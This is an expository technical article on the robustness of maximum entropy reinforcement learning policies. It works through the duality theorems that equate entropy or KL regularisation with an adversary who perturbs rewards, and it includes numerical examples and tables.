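# Robustness of maximum entropy policies to errors in the reward and the dynamics

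## Entropy bonuses and worst-case planning: the background

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt RL, adds to that score a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. One common reason for the bonus is that it makes the program explore more widely while it learns. Another is robustness, since a program trained with the bonus may keep working when the score or the environment differs from the one in training. Several theorems make this robustness precise by equating the bonus with a worst-case calculation.

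### Agents, rewards and dynamics

The *agent* is the program that learns. At each step it observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A *policy*, written pi, gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. An episode lasts T steps, where T is the *horizon*. For a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target, the state contains the positions of the arm and puck, an action is a set of motor commands, and the dynamics are the physics of the arm, puck and table.

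Some papers use an infinite horizon and multiply a reward t steps ahead by gamma^t, with gamma below one. This is equivalent to an episode that ends at each step with probability 1 − gamma.

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. When the agent can see the whole state, some deterministic policy achieves that maximum, so randomising cannot improve on it.

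### Entropy and the softmax policy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. For probabilities p(x) it is

H(p) = −sum over x of p(x) log p(x),

and with natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a coin with two heads has none.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

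KL(p || q) = sum over x of p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ).

The KL divergence of the 90/10 coin from the fair coin is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.368 nats. The divergence of the fair coin from the 90/10 coin is 0.511 nats, so the order matters. The 90/10 coin's entropy and its divergence from the fair coin add up to 0.693, which is log 2. In general, with n options, the entropy of p is log n minus the KL divergence of p from the uniform distribution. An entropy bonus is therefore, up to a constant, a penalty for departing from uniform choice.

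MaxEnt RL chooses the policy that maximises

E[ sum over t of ( r(s_t, a_t) + alpha H(pi(·|s_t)) ) ].

The *temperature* alpha sets how many units of reward one nat of entropy is worth. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which describes a leading MaxEnt algorithm, SAC, points out that the best policy therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but under the MaxEnt objective it has the same effect on the policy as dividing alpha by ten. This matters for any robustness claim, because a value of alpha tells us little until we know the scale of the rewards.

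With a single step and a single state the problem has an exact solution:

pi\*(a) = exp(r(a)/alpha) / Z, where Z = sum over b of exp(r(b)/alpha).

Substituting the formula for pi\* into the objective, expected reward plus alpha times entropy, gives alpha log Z − alpha KL(pi || pi\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when pi equals pi\*, so pi\* is the unique best policy. Researchers call pi\* a softmax, or Boltzmann, policy.

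On a slot machine with two levers that pay 2 and 1, the softmax policy at alpha = 1 pulls the better lever 73% of the time. It earns 1.73 in expected reward and 0.58 in entropy bonus, for a total of 2.31, compared with 2 for always pulling the better lever. At alpha = 0.1 the policy pulls the better lever 99.995% of the time, and at alpha = 10 only 52.5%. As alpha goes to zero, the policy settles on the best action and the objective reduces to expected reward, while as alpha goes to infinity the choice becomes uniform regardless of the rewards.

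The uniform distribution is only one possible baseline. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use an arbitrary *reference policy* pi0 and penalize the agent by alpha times its KL divergence from pi0. The optimal policy is then proportional to pi0(a) exp(r(a)/alpha), and it approaches pi0 at very high temperatures. In longer episodes, the policy keeps this exponential form, but the *soft Q-value* replaces the immediate reward, as Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) describe in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. The soft Q-value is the immediate reward plus the expected rewards and entropy bonuses of all later steps.

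### Errors in the reward and errors in the dynamics

The designer of an agent writes a reward function and often builds a simulator as well, and either can be wrong.

Suppose a household robot earns 5 points for a table clear of dishes. It can earn them by putting dirty plates back in the cupboard, which is worth nothing to the owner. The agent trains on the *proxy reward*, here 5, while the *true reward* is the value to the owner, here zero. The *overestimate* Delta is the proxy reward minus the true reward, here 5. Delta is negative wherever the proxy reward is lower than the true reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) treat such gaps as normal in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* They suggest that in most problems where one might use reinforcement learning, nobody observes the true reward, and the reward function in the code is an imperfect belief about the goal.

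When the error is in the dynamics rather than the reward, the agent has the right goal, but its actions don't have the effects it learned to expect. This happens to a driver who learned to brake on dry roads and then drives onto ice, and to a robot trained in a simulator with the wrong friction.

The two errors also differ mathematically. A policy's expected total reward is a sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. An error in the reward function changes only the rewards, while an error in the dynamics changes the weights because the agent ends up in different states. This makes guarantees about errors in the dynamics harder to prove.

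### The robust problem and its set

Robust reinforcement learning deals with such errors by planning for the worst of them. It chooses the policy that solves

max over pi of min over r~ in R and p~ in P of E[ sum over t of r~(s_t, a_t) ],

where R is a set of reward functions, P is a set of dynamics, and the expectation runs under p~. One can read the formula as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks whatever reward and dynamics hurt that policy most. The adversary may not leave the two sets. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical set of rewards as all those within a distance epsilon of the *nominal* reward, the one in training, and call epsilon the adversary's *budget*. They add the condition that a changed reward must not exceed the original everywhere, since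 otherwise the adversary could only help.

A claim that a policy is robust can't be assessed without specifying the set of rewards or dynamics the adversary may choose from. Suppose the adversary in the two-lever example can remove 1.5 units of reward in total. If it may take at most 0.75 from each lever, the best policy is to pull the first lever every time, which guarantees 1.25. If it may take the whole 1.5 from either lever, that policy guarantees only 0.5, and the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which guarantees 0.75. The nominal reward and the total damage are the same in both cases, but only the second set gives the agent a reason to randomise. A set containing every conceivable reward function would be useless, since all policies do equally badly against it.

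Worst-case robustness also differs from good average performance across many environments. The usual way to improve that average performance is *domain randomization*, which trains a policy on a random mixture of simulators. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 in nine environments out of ten and nothing in the tenth, while another earns 7 in all of them. The first has the higher average, 9 against 7, but its worst case is 0 rather than 7. If half the environments were hard, the first policy's average would drop to 5, but both policies' worst cases would stay the same. Eysenbach (2021), in *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems*, considers it an advantage of the worst-case approach that it doesn't depend on the proportion of hard cases. The drawback is that one very improbable environment can determine the policy.

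### From a prediction game to a claim about control

The link between entropy and worst cases predates MaxEnt RL and began with prediction. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) describes a game in which a forecaster announces a probability distribution, Nature produces an outcome, and the forecaster loses the negative logarithm of the probability announced for that outcome. The forecaster knows only that Nature's distribution belongs to a certain set. Under broad conditions, including that the set is closed and convex, the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss is the member of the set with the highest entropy.

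If the chance of rain lies between 60% and 90%, the forecast with the highest entropy is 60%, and its expected log loss is at most 0.673 nats. The expected loss from forecasting the midpoint, 75%, can reach 0.727 nats. Grünwald and Dawid credit the result to Topsøe (1979); their contribution was to extend it to other measures of loss. They decline to recommend the principle and warn that minimax reasoning has its own problems.

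Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the result to sequences of decisions, where each action can depend only on the states revealed so far. The distribution that minimises the worst-case prediction loss is then a softmax policy of the kind MaxEnt RL produces. Ziebart (2010) developed the method in his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and applied it to the routes of taxi drivers, using more than 100,000 miles of driving data. In this work the softmax policy predicts what someone else will do, and the guarantee limits how wrong the prediction can be. It does not cover how much reward an agent would collect by acting on such a policy in an altered world.

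In Ortega and Lee's 2014 paper, a decision-maker penalized for KL divergence from a reference policy behaves exactly like one who faces an imaginary opponent. The opponent can reduce the payoff of each option, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. Its best strategy is to reduce the payoffs of attractive options until every option has the same net payoff. Spreading probability over several options then protects the decision-maker, because the opponent's reductions grow as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The paper treats a single decision, on the grounds that a whole plan can always be regarded as one choice made at the start.

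Roboticists, meanwhile, had arrived at a looser version of the idea. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues argued in 2017 that an agent that has learned many ways of doing a task has more options when something disturbs it. A year later the SAC paper stated that maximum entropy policies are robust to errors in the model and in estimation, citing Ziebart's thesis. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a small legged robot, the Minitaur, trained on flat ground for about two hours and then coped with a slope, wooden blocks and steps it had never encountered. The paper attributes this to entropy maximisation. That may be right, but the result shows only that the policy generalised, and identifying the cause would require a comparison with the same robot trained without the bonus.

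Eysenbach and Levine (2019) asked what problem MaxEnt RL solves, given that it does not maximise expected reward. They answered that it solves problems in which the reward is uncertain, and they supported this answer with two results.

The first concerns an agent that must keep trying until it finds an unknown goal. One of their illustrations is a cookie in one of two jars. Suppose the chances are 90% for the left jar and 10% for the right. An agent that always opens the left jar will never find the cookie if it is in the right one. An agent that picks each jar with a fixed probability needs the fewest tries on average when those probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the chances. Here that means picking the left jar 75% of the time and the right 25%, which takes 1.6 tries on average. The softmax policy at alpha = 1 gives these same probabilities when the reward for each jar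 is half the logarithm of its chance.

The calculation assumes that the agent forgets its failures. An agent that remembered finding the left jar empty would open the right one next and need only 1.1 tries on average. The paper's more serious example, a physician who tries one treatment after another, has the same weakness, since a physician would not normally prescribe a drug again after it failed last week. The result also needs a reward function that already encodes the correct belief about the goal. For tasks of more than one step, the proof shows that such a reward exists but gives no method for finding it, a limitation stated in the paper.

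Eysenbach and Levine's second result is a theorem that equates the MaxEnt objective with a worst case over a particular set of reward functions. The intuition comes from rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock is easy to beat. They concluded from the two results that MaxEnt RL may be especially suitable when the goal is uncertain, including when a designer is unsure what the right reward should be. The theorem helps that designer only if the true reward lies in the set, and the designer cannot choose the set freely because the entropy term fixes its shape.

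In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, the same two researchers (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) restated the reward theorem with an explicit budget and added a theorem on changed dynamics, which holds only if the agent trains on a transformed, more pessimistic reward. To their knowledge, nobody had formally proved the roboticists' conjecture before, although many papers had repeated it.

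In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) list robustness among the common explanations for the success of MaxEnt methods, along with better exploration and a smoother optimisation problem. They also note that most recent work on learned robot control still uses methods outside the MaxEnt framework, such as PPO. The usual reasons are computing requirements, sensitivity to settings and ease of customisation, and SAC has also performed worse in a number of comparisons.

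## Why an entropy bonus acts like an adversary who changes the reward

The reward theorem depends on the fact that a policy's entropy is itself the solution of a minimisation problem. The prediction game of Grünwald and Dawid shows why. If the outcomes are an agent's actions, drawn from pi, and the forecaster announces q, the expected log loss is

−sum over a of pi(a) log q(a) = H(pi) + KL(pi || q).

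The divergence vanishes when q equals pi, so the smallest expected loss over all q is H(pi).

Now let an adversary choose q and use it to set the rewards. Adding the expected reward to both sides gives, at alpha = 1,

E_pi[r(a)] + H(pi) = min over q of E_pi[ r(a) − log q(a) ].

The left side is the MaxEnt objective for a single decision. The right side is the expected reward under the worst reward function of the form r − log q, where q can be any policy. Eysenbach and Levine proved their 2019 theorem this way, and its robust set consists of all reward functions of this form.

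### From entropy to a price on reward changes

The 2021 version of the theorem lets the adversary choose any reward function r~, including ones that do not come from a probability distribution. Treat the training reward r as the proxy and r~ as the true reward, so that Delta = r − r~ is the overestimate. Any function Delta yields a distribution if one exponentiates and normalises it:

q(a) = exp(Delta(a)/alpha) / sum over b of exp(Delta(b)/alpha).

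Putting this q into the forecaster's problem and multiplying by alpha gives

alpha H(pi) = min over Delta of { alpha log sum_a exp(Delta(a)/alpha) − E_pi[Delta(a)] }.

The first term in the braces is the *log-sum-exp* function, a smoothed maximum. It always exceeds the largest Delta, but by at most alpha log n for n actions. Negative entropy and log-sum-exp are *convex duals*, meaning that an optimisation of this kind recovers either function from the other. The softmax policy comes from the same duality in the other direction.

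Adding the expected reward to both sides turns the identity into a game:

E_pi[r] + alpha H(pi) = min over Delta of { E_pi[r − Delta] + alpha log sum_a exp(Delta(a)/alpha) }.

The adversary lowers the reward of each action a by Delta(a) and incurs a penalty that depends mostly on the largest cut. At alpha = 1, cutting the reward of one of two levers by 3 and leaving the other unchanged incurs a penalty of 3.05. An agent that always pulls the first lever loses 3, nearly the whole penalty, while an agent that chooses a lever by tossing a fair coin loses only 1.5 on average, about half of it. The entropy bonus equals the penalty minus the agent's expected loss when the adversary chooses the cuts that minimize this difference.

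### Theorem 4.1 and its budget

A price is less useful to a designer than a list of the reward functions that the guarantee covers. Theorem 4.1 of Eysenbach and Levine (2021) replaces the price with a budget. It assumes that the reward is finite and that the policy gives every action positive probability. Under these conditions, and with alpha = 1, the theorem asserts that some positive epsilon exists for which

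min over r~ in R(pi) of E_pi[ sum_t r~(s_t, a_t) ] = E_pi[ sum_t ( r(s_t, a_t) + H(pi(·|s_t)) ) ]

for every policy pi, where R(pi) contains the reward functions r~ that satisfy

E_pi[ sum_t log sum_a exp( r(s_t, a) − r~(s_t, a) ) ] ≤ epsilon.

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the inner sum. The proof uses the KKT conditions, a standard result about convex problems, to replace a constraint with a penalty in the objective. When the penalty has a weight of one, the duality identity turns it into the entropy term. The minimising reward function is r − log pi, or r − alpha log pi at a general temperature. The proof requires only the adversary's problem to be convex, not the policy or the dynamics.

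The proof loses a constant along the way. Trading the constraint "cost ≤ epsilon" for a penalty should add the term "cost − epsilon" to the objective, and the penalised problem in the proof leaves out the −epsilon. The following calculation, which is not Eysenbach and Levine's, shows how much this matters. Take a single state and alpha = 1. If Delta satisfies the constraint with budget epsilon, then Delta − epsilon satisfies it with a budget of zero, and the reverse also holds. The set with budget epsilon therefore consists of the zero-budget reward functions with epsilon subtracted from the reward of every action. The worst case falls by exactly that amount:

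worst case with budget epsilon = E_pi[r] + H(pi) − epsilon.

The same holds for the total budget of an episode of T steps. The theorem's equality therefore holds only at epsilon = 0. For the two levers with rewards 2 and 1, the softmax policy has a MaxEnt objective of 2.313, but its worst case with a budget of 0.5 is 1.813.

This slip does not change which policy is best, since every policy's worst case falls by the same epsilon. But the constant still matters because it determines which reward functions the guarantee covers. The 2019 theorem has no budget, and its equality is exact.

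### Measuring from a reference policy

In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) identified the awkward consequence that, with discrete actions and a budget of zero, the set contains only rewards at least as high as those in training. The constraint in each state is that exp(Delta/alpha), summed over the actions, is at most 1. Every term is positive, so no single term can exceed 1, and no Delta can be above zero. The worst-case reward r − alpha log pi is at least r because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. On the two levers, it raises the payoffs from 2 and 1 to 2.313 each.

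The training reward lies outside this set, since setting every Delta to zero makes the sum equal to n. This is why the "worst case" of 2.313 can exceed the 1.731 that the softmax policy earns in training. The guarantee is true, but it doesn't help a designer who fears that the proxy is too generous. Eysenbach and Levine noted the problem in an appendix to their 2019 paper, describing the rewards in the set as "easier" than the original.

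With continuous actions, unlike discrete ones, log pi can be positive because a probability density can exceed 1, so the worst-case reward can be lower than the original reward for some actions. But the entropy of a density depends on the units of the action, and so does a guarantee stated in terms of entropy. Recording a robot's movements in millimetres instead of metres adds log 1000, or 6.9 nats, to the entropy at every step without changing the robot's behaviour.

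Brekelmans and colleagues repair the guarantee by measuring divergence from a reference policy pi0 in place of entropy. The duality identity becomes

−alpha KL(pi || pi0) = min over Delta of { alpha log sum_a pi0(a) exp(Delta(a)/alpha) − E_pi[Delta(a)] },

and the robust set contains every r~ = r − Delta for which, in each state s,

sum over a of pi0(a|s) exp( Delta(s,a)/alpha ) ≤ 1.

In words, the average of exp(Delta/alpha) over the reference policy's actions must be at most 1. For a single decision, every reward function in this set satisfies

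E_pi[r~] ≥ E_pi[r] − alpha KL(pi || pi0).

The right side is the *regularised value*, and the bound is tight. The worst-case overestimate is Delta = alpha log(pi/pi0), which is positive for actions the policy takes more often than the reference policy does and negative for actions it takes less often. The training reward now belongs to the set because Delta = 0 gives an average of exactly 1.

The adversary can lower some rewards as long as it raises others in the same state. It cannot lower the expected reward of the reference policy, because the divergence in the guarantee is zero when pi = pi0. Anyone relying on the guarantee therefore assumes that the proxy does not overstate how well the reference policy does.

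When pi0 is uniform over n actions, the condition is that exp(Delta/alpha) sums to at most n over the actions. At alpha = 1, this is the constraint of Theorem 4.1 for a single state with a budget of log n, and the regularised value is the MaxEnt objective minus log n. A positive budget can therefore be sensible, as long as one subtracts it from the guarantee. Eysenbach and Levine showed in 2019 that shifting every reward function in the set by the same constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but they warned that the policy is not robust against all of the shifted sets at once. The choice of constant also affects whether a higher temperature appears to enlarge or shrink the robust set.

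The exponential penalty in Ortega and Lee's 2014 game is a slightly different price. In the form that Brekelmans and colleagues give, it is

alpha ( sum over a of pi0(a) exp(Delta(a)/alpha) − 1 ).

The exponential penalty is never lower than the logarithmic one, and the two are equal when the average of exp(Delta/alpha) is 1. If the adversary cuts every reward by a further 5, it does 5 more damage, but the logarithmic penalty also rises by 5, so its best choice is not unique. Under the exponential penalty, only one choice is best, and for that choice the average is exactly 1. The two games therefore have the same value, and the exponential penalty also determines the constant subtracted from every reward.

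### The two levers and the indifference condition

In the two-lever example, with rewards of 2 and 1, alpha = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the softmax policy has an expected reward of 1.731 in training. Its divergence from the reference policy is 0.111 nats, so its guaranteed value is 1.731 − 0.111 = 1.620. The adversary achieves this worst case by lowering the first lever's reward by 0.380 and raising the second's by 0.620.

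The greedy policy always pulls the first lever, so the adversary can raise the second lever's reward without limit and without increasing the agent's return. Each increase lets the adversary cut the first lever's reward further, up to a limit of log 2, or 0.693. The greedy policy's worst case therefore approaches 1.307. The table compares these two policies with two others over the same set.

| Probability of each lever | Expected reward in training | Worst-case payoffs | Worst-case expected reward |
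|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.731 and 0.269 (softmax) | 1.731 | 1.620 and 1.620 | 1.620 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.412 and 2.609 | 1.532 |
| 1 and 0 (greedy) | 2 | close to 1.307, and very high | approaches 1.307 |

Compared with the greedy policy, the softmax policy gives up 0.269 of expected reward in training and gains 0.313 in the worst case.

Only against the softmax policy does the adversary make the two levers equally good. The fair coin's worst case still pays more on the first lever, so an agent tossing a coin could do better against those payoffs by pulling the first lever more often. The 90/10 policy has the opposite problem, because its worst case makes the second lever the better one. At the softmax policy neither change would help. Game theorists call this an *indifference condition*, and it holds in any equilibrium where a player randomises. In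 this setting it reads

r(a) − Delta(a) = V for every action a that the policy uses, where V = alpha log sum_b pi0(b) exp(r(b)/alpha).

V, which is 1.620 here, is also the highest regularised value any policy can reach. Brekelmans and colleagues credit the condition for single decisions to Ortega and Lee, and use it to test whether a computed policy is optimal, because the modified payoffs are unequal for a suboptimal policy.

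The agent's exact probabilities matter even though both levers pay 1.620, because the adversary moves second. If the agent chose the first lever more often, the adversary would cut that lever's payoff further. We can also use the equal payoffs to prove that the softmax policy is the best one. The payoffs (1.620, 1.620) belong to the robust set, and every policy earns 1.620 under them, so no policy can guarantee more than the 1.620 that the softmax policy guarantees.

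### Decisions over many steps

For longer episodes, impose the same condition in every state. The one-step guarantee then applies at each state the agent visits, and adding up the steps gives

E_pi[ sum_t r~(s_t, a_t) ] ≥ E_pi[ sum_t ( r(s_t, a_t) − alpha KL(pi(·|s_t) || pi0(·|s_t)) ) ].

The indifference condition carries over too, with the soft Q-value in place of the immediate reward. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst-case overestimate for the optimal policy is

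Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the regularised value from state s onwards. Researchers call this difference the *advantage* of the action. The adversary takes away exactly the amount by which an action beats the value of its state, and it compensates the actions that fall short.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while the other gives no reward but leads to the two levers. With alpha still 1 and a uniform reference policy in both rooms, the lever room has a value of 1.620, the whole problem has a value of 1.357, and the best policy chooses the door to the levers 65% of the time. In the worst case, the adversary lowers the reward for that door from 0 to -0.263, sets the reward for each lever to 1.620, and raises the reward for the other door from 1 to 1.357. Every route then gives a total reward of 1.357.

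This happens in general. Subtracting the advantage from the training reward leaves V(s) minus the discounted expected value of the next state. Along any path these terms cancel except for the value of the starting state, so every policy earns the same expected total under the worst-case reward. As with the two levers, the optimal regularised policy guarantees exactly this total, and no policy can guarantee more.

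Brekelmans and colleagues plotted the adversary's changes to the reward in a small grid world. The agent receives 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping into water, and the discount factor is 0.99. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right, towards the pill, and raises the reward for moving up or down, towards the water. With weak regularisation, the policy is almost deterministic and the adversary's changes are small. The plots confirm the algebra for this task, but they do not show whether real mistakes in a reward function look like these changes.

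### A fixed set or one that depends on the policy

The condition above applies in every state separately. Theorem 4.1 instead applies it on average over the states that the policy visits, so the adversary can exceed the limit in one state and make up for it in another. For any given policy, the worst case is the same under both rules if the total limit is the same, although the two rules allow different sets of reward functions.

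Suppose a cleaning robot spends 90% of its steps in the kitchen and 10% in the garage. An adversary lowers every reward in the garage by 9 and raises every reward in the kitchen by 1. The robot's average reward per step stays the same, so the averaged rule allows the change even if the budget leaves no room for a net cut. A policy that spent half its time in the garage would lose 4 per step, but this reward function is not in that policy's set. The state-by-state rule excludes the change for both policies, since it never allows the adversary to lower the reward for every action in a state.

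Eysenbach and Levine write the adversary's set of reward functions as R(pi) and explain that the adversary can look at where the policy goes before choosing the reward. In their worked examples, they use a smaller set with a budget of epsilon/T in every state, and they describe this adversary as weaker. It still does just as much damage, because the smaller set contains the worst reward function from the larger one.

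The state-by-state set depends only on the proxy, the temperature and the reference policy, so a designer can judge before training whether the true reward is likely to belong to it. The averaged set also depends on the policy being evaluated, so the designer can't judge this until the policy exists. It also means that each policy faces its own set of reward functions, whereas in the usual robust problem all policies face the same set. However, the averaged set covers more reward functions for the policy that the designer ends up with.

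### Starting from the set a designer wants

A designer may instead start with a list of plausible reward functions and look for a policy that does well on the worst of them. Eysenbach and Levine show that MaxEnt RL can solve any such problem in principle. If pi\* is the most robust policy for the list, then training with the reward log pi\* produces it. But the designer must already know pi\* to write down that reward, so the result has little practical use.

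They also propose an approximate method that does not need the answer in advance. It searches for training rewards whose robust set contains every reward function on the list, and picks the one with the highest MaxEnt objective. Since the robust set contains only increases to the training reward, the training reward must be pessimistic compared with everything on the list. On ten problems with five levers and five candidate reward functions each, the method reached an average of 91% of the best possible worst-case reward. Choosing levers at random reached 60%, and choosing the lever whose lowest candidate reward was highest reached 56%. The method lost some reward because it also protected against many reward functions that were not on the list.

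Brekelmans and colleagues report that Derman, Geist and Mannor also start from the set of reward functions and work out which regulariser it implies. For the KL penalty, they derive the same modified objective from a smaller robust set with a different shape. More than one set can therefore give the same objective, and training on that objective protects against every reward function in the larger set.

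### Other convex regularisers

Entropy is only one way to regularise a policy. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extend the duality argument to a much wider class. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* mu, the discounted share of time that it spends on each pair of state and action. Expected reward is a linear function of mu. Their main theorem covers any objective R(mu) that is concave and meets a mild continuity condition:

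max over mu of R(mu) = min over r' of { RL(r') + C(r') }.

Here RL(r') is the highest expected reward that any policy can earn under r', and C(r') is a penalty that depends on the shape of R. The adversary chooses the reward first and the agent responds, but the value of the game would be the same if the agent moved first.

For an objective of the form "expected reward minus alpha times a convex penalty", the price depends on Delta, the gap between r and r'. With the entropy penalty of SAC, Husain and colleagues find that it equals

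alpha ( max over s of [ average over a of exp(Delta(s,a)/alpha) ] − 1 ),

where the average gives every action equal weight. The single worst state sets the price. This agrees with the state-by-state set, because the price is at most zero exactly when the condition of Brekelmans and colleagues holds in every state.

The theorem also applies when there is no reward function. It covers an agent that explores by maximising the entropy of its occupancy measure, and one that imitates an expert by keeping its occupancy measure close to the expert's. In both cases the agent's policy is the best response to some worst-case reward. Husain and colleagues find a similar link with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The errors in those estimates from one step to the next take the place of Delta, so tolerating small errors amounts to tolerating small changes in the reward.

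A regularised policy is always optimal for the worst-case reward, in the ordinary sense of maximising expected reward. With the entropy penalty, however, every other policy is optimal for that reward too, because the reward has the form V(s) minus the discounted value of the next state. The useful part of the result is the guaranteed value, which differs between policies.

The generality also has a drawback. Husain and colleagues derive a penalty for each reward function the adversary might choose, but someone still has to turn those penalties into a set of reward functions that a designer can inspect. Brekelmans and colleagues do this for a family of divergences that includes KL. Some divergences in the family lead to policies that give poor actions zero probability, which the KL penalty never does when the reference policy gives every action some probability. In one of their examples, two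 actions have values of 1.1 and 0.8, and the regularised policy always takes the first. The adversary still changes the rewards in this case, but it no longer makes the two actions equally good.

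## How much reward error the robust set contains

In each state, an overestimate Delta belongs to the KL-based robust set if the average of exp(Delta/alpha) over the reference policy's actions is at most 1. A designer who suspects a particular error in the proxy can check it against this condition.

### The largest overestimate of a single action

Every term in the average is positive, so each must be smaller than 1. For a single action this means

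Delta(a) < alpha log( 1/pi0(a) ),

which is alpha log n when the reference policy gives n actions equal weight. The table shows this limit in units of reward. The two lower temperatures are ones that Eysenbach and Levine used in experiments with simulated robots.

| Number of actions | alpha = 1 | alpha = 0.2 | alpha = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.139 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 0.461 | 0.023 |
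| 1,000 | 6.908 | 1.382 | 0.069 |
| 50,000 | 10.820 | 2.164 | 0.108 |

The limit is proportional to the temperature but grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. The reward that gave the household robot 5 points for hiding dirty plates in a cupboard was 5 points too high. At alpha = 1, the set can contain this error if the robot has at least 149 equally weighted actions. At alpha = 0.2, the robot would need about 72 billion such actions.

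With an uneven reference policy, the limit is highest for the actions that the policy rarely takes. If it takes one action 90% of the time and another 10%, the limits at alpha = 1 are 0.105 and 2.303 respectively. The set therefore allows the largest reward errors on the actions that depart most from the reference behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to groups of actions. If the proxy overrates every action in a group by the same amount, and the reference policy chooses from that group with probability f, that amount must be below alpha log(1/f). When half of the actions are overrated and alpha = 1, the limit is 0.693, whether there are ten actions or 50,000.

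### Every cut requires increases elsewhere

The adversary can cut a reward by up to the limit in the table only if it raises other rewards. With ten equally weighted actions and alpha = 1, the values of exp(Delta) may add up to at most 10. An action with an unchanged reward contributes 1. Cutting one reward by 1 increases that action's contribution to 2.718, so the adversary must lower the other nine contributions by at least 1.718 in total by raising some of their rewards.

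| Cut to one action's reward | Increase for each of the other nine, if equal | Fewest other actions whose reward must rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 7 |
| 2.2 | 2.22 | 9 |
| 2.3 | 5.85 | 9 |

The last column follows because raising an action's reward, however much, lowers its contribution by at most 1. One enormous increase therefore can't offset a large cut. With 1,000 actions and alpha = 1, the set includes the cupboard error if the proxy also underrates each of the other 999 actions by 0.16. The increases could be concentrated on fewer actions, but at least 148 would be needed.

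Jensen's inequality sharpens the earlier result that the adversary cannot lower the reference policy's expected reward. Because the exponential function is convex,

exp( sum over a of pi0(a) Delta(a)/alpha ) ≤ sum over a of pi0(a) exp( Delta(a)/alpha ) ≤ 1,

and so the average of Delta under the reference policy cannot be positive. It is in fact negative for every error in the set except Delta = 0. When the adversary cuts one of the ten rewards by 1 and raises the others by 0.21, the average reward goes up by 0.09, and with a cut of 2 it goes up by 0.91.

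A proxy that overrates one action and is right about all the others is therefore outside the robust set at every temperature, however small the error. This is awkward because designers naturally worry about isolated loopholes.

The condition also excludes harmless errors. If the proxy overrates every action by 3, the average of exp(Delta/alpha) is above 1, but the ranking of policies for a single decision is unchanged. Each policy earns 3 less than its proxy reward. A designer can likewise cover the cupboard error by subtracting a constant from the guaranteed value. With 1,000 actions and an otherwise correct proxy, the constant is 0.14 at alpha = 1 and 3.62 at alpha = 0.2.

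In longer episodes, an error that is equal across actions is harmless only if it is also the same in every state and the policy can't change the episode's length. A proxy reward that overrates everything a cleaning robot does in the garage by 3, and nothing it does in the kitchen, gives the robot a reason to go to the garage.

### Why two papers disagree about temperature

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine find that raising the temperature shrinks the robust set for reward errors. They call this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a larger entropy bonus to give more protection. Brekelmans and colleagues find that raising the temperature enlarges the robust set. Both calculations are correct, but they concern different sets.

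Eysenbach and Levine use the entropy version with a budget of zero, which requires exp(Delta/alpha) to add up to at most 1. This set contains only increases in reward. For a given increase u, exp(−u/alpha) grows with alpha, so a reward function that meets the condition at one temperature may fail it at a higher one. If the adversary raises all n rewards equally, each must go up by at least alpha log n. With two levers, this minimum is 0.139 at alpha = 0.2 and 6.93 at alpha = 10.

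The KL version replaces the sum with an average over the reference policy. Its condition is equivalent to

alpha log( sum over a of pi0(a) exp(Delta(a)/alpha) ) ≤ 0.

The left side falls as the temperature alpha rises, so every error that meets the condition at one temperature also meets it at all higher ones. Suppose the adversary cuts the reward of the better of the two levers by 0.5. With a uniform reference policy, the condition can be met only if alpha exceeds 0.72. The other lever's reward must rise by at least 1.05 at alpha = 1, but by only 0.53 at alpha = 10.

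For a uniform reference policy, the entropy and KL versions of the robust set have the same shape and differ only in position. Brekelmans and colleagues show that subtracting alpha log n from every reward in the entropy version produces the KL version. Leaving out the reference policy therefore shifts the set by alpha log n, and raising the temperature alpha then moves the set away from the training reward faster than it widens the set.

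As alpha approaches zero, both sets approach the same set, which contains only increases in reward. As alpha goes to infinity, the KL set approaches the set of all reward functions under which the reference policy earns at least as much as it does under the proxy. The entropy set instead shifts towards ever higher rewards, so any particular reward function is eventually no longer in it.

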